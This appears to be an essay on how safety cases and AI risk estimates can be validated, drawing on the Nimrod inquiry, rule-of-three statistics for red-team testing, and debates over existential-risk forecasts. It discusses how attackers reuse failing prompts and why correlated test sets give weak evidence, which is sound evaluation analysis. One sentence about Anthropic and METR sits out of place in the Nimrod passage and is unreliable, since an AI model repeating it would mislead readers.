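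The project team had also engaged QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports, so its independence from the manufacturer made no difference. At Anthropic, METR did study the evidence closely, but it could not publish most of it.

Haddon-Cave traced many of these failures to a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for thirty years. People who believed this had little reason to search for dangers, and the safety case became paperwork. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely. The people responsible did not reconsider the risk from the ducts after this warning.

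Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general. Many were long, hard to understand and written by outside contractors with little help from the people who flew or maintained the equipment. Some were self-fulfilling, because their writers set out to show that a system was safe and collected evidence to match. He recommended keeping them short and easy to understand, and calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues similarly warn of "paper safety" in AI.

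#### What an inquiry can show

Unlike reviewers before release, accident investigators know which danger was real and can compare what people wrote at the time with what they admit later. Haddon-Cave could follow one hazard from the first inspection to the final approval and identify each person or organisation that could have stopped it.

But knowing the outcome can make a danger seem more obvious than it was. The Nimrod's safety case listed many hazards, and only one of them destroyed the aircraft. To judge whether its reviewers were careless or unlucky, an investigator should also look at how they treated the other hazards. The number of hazards left open and the adviser's failure to read the reports are strong evidence of carelessness, and they would have been faults even if the aircraft had not crashed.

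Inquiries also examine only failures. If 100 safety cases each lead engineers to remove a fatal flaw and another safety case misses one, only the last will lead to an inquiry. *The Nimrod Review* is therefore good evidence of how a safety case can fail, but it cannot show how often safety cases fail or whether aviation would be safer without them.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

For a NASA-sponsored study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They grouped the claimed benefits of assurance cases under seven headings. For each, they gathered evidence for and against the benefit and described the mechanism that might produce it. For example, writing out an argument might help engineers notice a gap or help a regulator understand a complicated system.

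An assurance case can work in one of these ways but not in another. A clear argument may save the regulator weeks of reading but make the design no safer. Engineers may also remove a hazard while writing a document that nobody else can follow. Practitioners' experience can help show how a benefit might arise, but to learn whether assurance cases prevent accidents, researchers would need to know how many accidents would have happened without them.

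#### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak

The simplest comparison is between accidents before and after a regulator starts to require safety cases. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required safety cases for offshore installations under regulations made in 1992, and no accident on a British platform has killed nearly as many people since. The requirement may well be part of the reason, but other changes came at about the same time. A different regulator took over offshore safety, and operators had to fit emergency valves to stop pipelines from feeding a fire.

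Chance alone could also produce the improvement. Governments tend to introduce new rules after a disaster, and disasters are rare, so the following years will usually look better whatever the rules are. Suppose an industry has a 2% chance of a major disaster each year. If a disaster leads to a reform that has no effect, there is still a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of no further disaster in the next thirty years.

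Researchers can get more data by counting gas leaks or small fires, which happen often enough to reveal a trend. However, a new rule may make companies report a larger share of them, so the count can rise even as the industry becomes safer. A measure that reduces small leaks may also do nothing to prevent the unusual combination of faults that causes a disaster.

A better test would be to introduce the requirement at different times in similar plants, ideally in random order. If leaks fell at each plant soon after its own safety case, but not at plants still waiting, a general improvement in technology would be an unlikely explanation. Regulators rarely want to delay a safety measure for an experiment, but they often have too few inspectors to introduce it everywhere at once, so choosing the order at random might add little delay.

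Researchers could also test part of the mechanism in a few days. They could give 40 teams of engineers the same design with ten hidden hazards. Half the teams would write a safety case, and the other half would spend the same number of hours on their usual analysis. If the first group found seven hazards on average and the second found five, writing the argument would have helped. The experiment would not show whether managers act on what the engineers find, which matters because the fire hazard was already on the list at BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence.

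## Judgements that no observation can settle

Trials, forecasts and accident records can correct a judgement only if assessors can compare it with something that happens. Safety frameworks mix three kinds of judgement that differ in this respect. *Correctable estimates*, such as how many novices finish a laboratory task with an AI system's help, concern events common enough to reveal an error in time. *Rare-event estimates*, such as the yearly chance of an epidemic caused with AI, also concern facts, but too few of the events will happen to correct the estimate before someone has to act on it. *Value judgements* concern how much risk is acceptable, who should bear it and what benefits could justify it, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about them.

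### The parts of one threshold

Stelling and colleagues quote one developer's framework, which sets a threshold at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber-attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anyone who applies this threshold has to make all three kinds of judgement.

| Words in the threshold | What someone has to judge | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "uplift with high impact cyber-attacks" | How much more often attackers succeed at realistic tasks with the system's help | Correctable estimate |
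| "additional expected harm" | How many more attacks there will be, and how much damage they will do | Correctable estimate for common crimes, rare-event estimate for disasters |
| "severe scale" | Which losses count as severe | Value judgement |
| "sufficient" | How much uplift would lead to such losses, and how high a chance of them is too high | Rare-event estimate and value judgement |

The word "sufficient" causes the most trouble. If two reviewers disagree about whether a model gives sufficient uplift, they may disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept, and the wording doesn't show which. Stelling and colleagues recommend that the company state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

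Older industries set explicit limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits are value judgements, and engineers can estimate the risk separately and compare it with them. AI developers mostly set thresholds for a system's capabilities instead, as a proxy for risk. The risk can then rise while the system stays below the threshold, for example because more criminals become active.

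Choosing a baseline also involves a value judgement. Many AI developers assess marginal risk, the risk a system adds to an existing situation, such as one where competitors' models are already available. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each of ten successive releases adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the total risk will be 2.6 times its starting level.

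Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose separating the value judgement from the measurement. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability, and engineers would then use statistical tests to check whether a system meets it. This would make clear who is responsible for the limit. But the engineers would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be, which depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a possible defect in an aircraft engine. Delaying a flight for an engine that turns out to be sound is better than taking off with a faulty one, so even weak evidence of a defect justifies a delay.

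*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how much the amount of testing needed can depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to give harmful answers to one test prompt in 1,000 or to one in 2,000, and considers only the lower rate acceptable. If releasing the worse system would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator should ask for about 4,600 harmless answers in a row. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the number rises to about 9,200. The tests cannot show which ratio is right.

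### How many clean trials a rare failure rate needs

Low failure rates are hard to demonstrate even if everyone agrees on the standard of evidence. Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials, each with the same chance *p* of failure.

Chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This equals 5% when *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, *n* trials in a row without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as an upper limit with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three. Supporting a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure (299,572 by Kaur's exact calculation). Supporting the aviation limit would take three billion flight hours without a failure, equivalent to 100 aircraft flying non-stop for about 3,400 years.

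The 300,000 trials are enough only if the system never fails. After a single failure, the developer would need about 474,000 trials in total to support the same failure rate. Even a system twice as good as required, with a true failure rate of one in 200,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends planning a test to limit both the chance of approving an unsafe system and the chance of rejecting a safe one. In this example, keeping those chances below 5% and 20% respectively would take nearly two million trials, and the system could fail up to 12 of them and still pass.

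Ordinary tests are much better at ruling out common failures. A run of 299 prompts with no failures is enough to support a failure rate below 1%, and Kaur found that seven of eight widely used sets of test prompts were at least that large. The largest had 2,100 prompts, which can support a failure rate below about one in 700.

#### When the system or its users change

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a developer runs 300,000 prompts without a failure, and 300 of them are in Swahili. The upper limit on the failure rate for Swahili alone is 1%. If Swahili speakers later account for half of all use, the overall rate could be as high as 0.5%, which is 500 times the limit the developer thought it had established. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests weighting each group of test results by how common its conditions are in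 practice. This corrects the average, but the developer still has only 300 trials in Swahili.

Developers often write many variations of a few prompt templates, and such similar prompts also provide less evidence than independent ones. Kaur estimates that with 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a set of prompts provides only as much evidence as an independent set about 29% of its size. The developer would then need about a million prompts instead of 300,000.

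An update may change the system's failure rate, so the developer has to restart its count of trials from zero unless it can show that the update does not affect the failures in question. A developer that replaces its model every eight months would have to run more than 1,200 trials a day to reach 300,000 before the next replacement. That is easy when each trial is an automated prompt, but impossible when each trial requires a different novice to work in a laboratory.

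Attackers make the calculation even less useful, because they search for prompts that cause failures and reuse them. A system might fail on one random prompt in a million and still fail every time for someone who has found the right wording. Testers who imitate attackers can provide stronger evidence than random prompts, but only if they succeed much more often against dangerous systems than against acceptable ones. Kaur points out that developers almost never report how often their testers succeed against a system known to be dangerous.

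The same limit applies outside AI. Rae and Alexander cite an analysis of the targets in standards for safety-critical systems, including IEC 61508, which has several levels of strictness. Even at the lowest level, the permitted failure rates are too low for anyone ever to demonstrate. Rae and Alexander conclude that experts who sign an estimate of such a rate are in practice endorsing the design and how engineers developed it, even though they express this as a probability.

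### Whether a risk estimate can be true

Researchers disagree about whether a risk estimate is a measurement or an endorsement, because they disagree about what risk is. Measurements and endorsements need different kinds of validation.

On the realist view, risk is a fact about the world, and an estimate of it is accurate or inaccurate whether or not anyone finds out. Rae and Alexander compare estimating risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If there are 250, a guess of 240 is better than 230, even if nobody counts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A person may not know whether a grass snake is poisonous, but there is no risk of being poisoned by one, because the species has no poison. According to Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), all the major forms of technological risk analysis treat probabilities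 as objective frequencies or tendencies, not merely as degrees of belief.

On the constructivist view, people cannot separate a risk from how they experience and describe it. To estimate the risk from the company's chat assistant, someone must first decide which harms to count, over what period, and whether to attribute to the assistant an attack that would have happened anyway. Different choices give different risks, and no measurement shows which choices are correct. On this view, a risk assessment records how people reached a decision and why they think it is justified.

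Suppose the company estimates that its assistant has a one in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a disaster. A realist would want to know how close this estimate is to the true probability. Nobody can observe that probability, so the realist has to rely on indirect checks, such as whether the same experts are well calibrated on nearer events and whether a second team gets a similar result. A constructivist would ask whether the company gave good reasons for its choices, whether the people at risk had a say and whether outsiders can follow the reasoning.

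Rae and colleagues describe another standard, from the risk researchers Aven and Heide, under which an estimate is valid if it adequately expresses the assessor's uncertainty. Two assessors with different knowledge could then give different but valid estimates. This standard is easier to meet, but even an assessor who knows little can meet it.

Rare events cause difficulties for both views. Realists cannot make their most important check, which is to compare the assessment with the truth. Constructivists could approve a carefully justified assessment that omits the hazard that later kills people. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, concludes that neither view is tenable, because statements about risk contain both facts and values, and that the task is to identify each and understand how they combine. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also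 takes a middle position, holding that risk exists whatever anyone thinks of it but that any description of it depends on the knowledge and choices of the people who produced it.

Rae and Alexander do not have to settle the dispute because they judge an estimate by its use, which they call "pragmatic validity". An estimate's accuracy does not matter if people use it only to explain how they reached a decision, but it has to describe the risk well if they use it to decide whether further safety measures are necessary. If the company used its figure of one in 100,000 to justify releasing the assistant, the figure would have to meet that stricter standard, and the company could not answer criticism by calling it a mere summary of the experts' discussion.

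This rule is sensible but hard to apply when several people use the same number. A researcher may publish an estimate to start a discussion, and a regulator may later quote it as a forecast. Under the rule, the regulator would have to validate the estimate again for the new purpose.

### The dispute over existential risk estimates

How an estimate is used matters most when governments might restrict a whole technology because of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity.

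Insurers can estimate the risk that a driver will crash because they have records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an enormous asteroid impact, though nobody has ever observed one, because they have data on thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that relates small impacts to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is neither a relevant record nor an adequate theory for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, for example, provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system.

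That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

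#### Whether a good record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot show whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to detect the difference in their Brier scores confidently.

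This overstates the difficulty, because an average over all events hides a fault that affects only the rarest ones. A better test looks only at the events to which the forecaster gave a 1% chance. By the rule of three, if 300 such events are independent and none of them happens, that is good evidence that 1% was too high. For many subjects, such as elections or industrial accidents, someone could collect 300 unlikely events. But the result would provide little evidence about extinction from AI, because those events are so different from it. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore still holds, but because there are no similar events to test, not because scoring is weak.

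#### The replies

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on estimates of their own. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that suit a range of possible estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean, and answering either question requires at least a rough estimate.

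A decision can imply an estimate even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. A government that rejects the measure because it costs more than it is worth is treating the chance of the catastrophe as less than 0.02%. The government may have good reasons to believe this, but it is still making a judgement even if it refuses to write down a number.

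Hickman adds that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this kind of point with the example of Lina Khan, then the head of an American regulator, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. This bewildered experts, who considered 15% extremely high. Still, her number made the disagreement obvious, which "techno-optimist" alone would not have done.

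Hickman's evidence for the value of forecasts is less convincing. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The warning was useful, but it is one success, and forecasters could soon check it. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones because those can soon be checked too.

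Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay on AI Snake Oil, raises what may be the most serious objection, which is that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but the same reasoning calls for policies that also help if the risk is high. Their reason for treating the two sides differently is that anyone who wants to restrict freedom should have to prove the need for it. This is a value judgement about which mistake is worse, and someone who thinks a preventable catastrophe would be worse than an unnecessary restriction could reasonably put the burden of proof on those who oppose restrictions.

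Another reader points out, against both sides, that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a single probability of extinction leaves unclear what precautions the forecaster assumed. People can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody acts, but AI companies try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean for AI. Forecasters also need to define the event. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* notes that terms like "existential catastrophe" can contain value judgements. For example, two forecasters could agree on the chance of permanent authoritarian rule but disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

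Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. Their case against restricting AI is weaker, because it also depends on assumptions about the size of the risk and how much a restriction would change it.

### What assessors can still check

Assessors can look for contradictions between estimates without knowing the true risk. For example, an expert who gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 cannot consistently give a 1% chance of one by 2040, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Removing contradictions makes the estimates usable but does not ensure that they are accurate, since an expert could consistently put every risk at zero.

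They can also report a range and describe how much knowledge supports it. Wilson and colleagues suggest explaining a range by comparing it with familiar chances. For example, a range of 25% to 50% runs from the chance of tossing two heads in a row to the chance of getting heads on a single toss. The assessor should separately rate the supporting knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. Without that rating, an estimate of 1% based on 10,000 pump records looks the same as one based on three people's opinions. Even basic statistical uncertainty often goes unreported. Wilson and colleagues found that studies of fairness in AI hiring tools gave no measure of variability for 75% of their results.

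Assessors should publish their reasons and any dissent, because an average can hide one expert's warning. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the estimates and Hickman defends them, but all three want to know the reasons for the disagreements. Assessors should also publish dissent about values, such as the psychiatrists' disagreement over chatbot answers, and the reasons for it.

### Whether the decision changes

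The most useful check is often whether a disagreement affects the decision. Ziosi and colleagues describe Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success, rather than looking for the best option under one forecast. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the method's suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested, but a simple version needs only arithmetic.

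Suppose the company's experts cannot agree on the chance that the chat assistant will contribute to a biological disaster in the coming year. Their defensible estimates run from one in a million to one in 1,000. The company values the damage from such a disaster at $100 billion, including the deaths, and considers three safety measures separately. The benefit of each measure is the chance of a disaster times $100 billion times the share of the risk it removes.

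| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Benefit if the chance is one in a million | Benefit if the chance is one in 1,000 | Worth its cost if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for the most dangerous questions | $20,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $50 million | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Identity checks for advanced biology questions | $2 million | 80% | $80,000 | $80 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| One-year delay | $200 million | 100% | $100,000 | $100 million | 1 in 500 |

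The filter is worth its cost across the whole range, so the company should install it without waiting for the experts to agree. The delay is not worth its cost anywhere in the range. The experts' disagreement affects only the identity checks, and for those they only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below one in 40,000, or one in 20,000 if the filter is already in place and has halved the risk.

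The company should then vary the value judgements. If it valued the damage at $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, a delay would be worth its cost if the chance of disaster were above one in 5,000, which is within the experts' range. Whether to delay therefore depends partly on how much weight to give a disaster, and biologists have no special authority on that. The people who would suffer the disaster might value the damage very differently from the company that would lose the sales.

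A different decision rule can also change the answer. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions with great uncertainty and harms that are hard to value. Suppose the company instead sets a firm limit of one in 100,000 per year. If the identity checks remove 80% of whatever gets past the filter, the two together would leave a tenth of the original risk. The company could then release the assistant only if the original chance was below one in 10,000, and the experts also disagree about whether it was.

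The test is reliable only if the company chooses the range fairly. If it wanted to avoid the identity checks, it could exclude everyone whose estimate was above one in 40,000 and then announce that the decision was robust. The company should therefore publish how it chose the range and let critics propose values outside it. When the decision changes within the range, the company can look for evidence on the input that most affects the decision, or start with a measure it can reverse, such as the identity checks.
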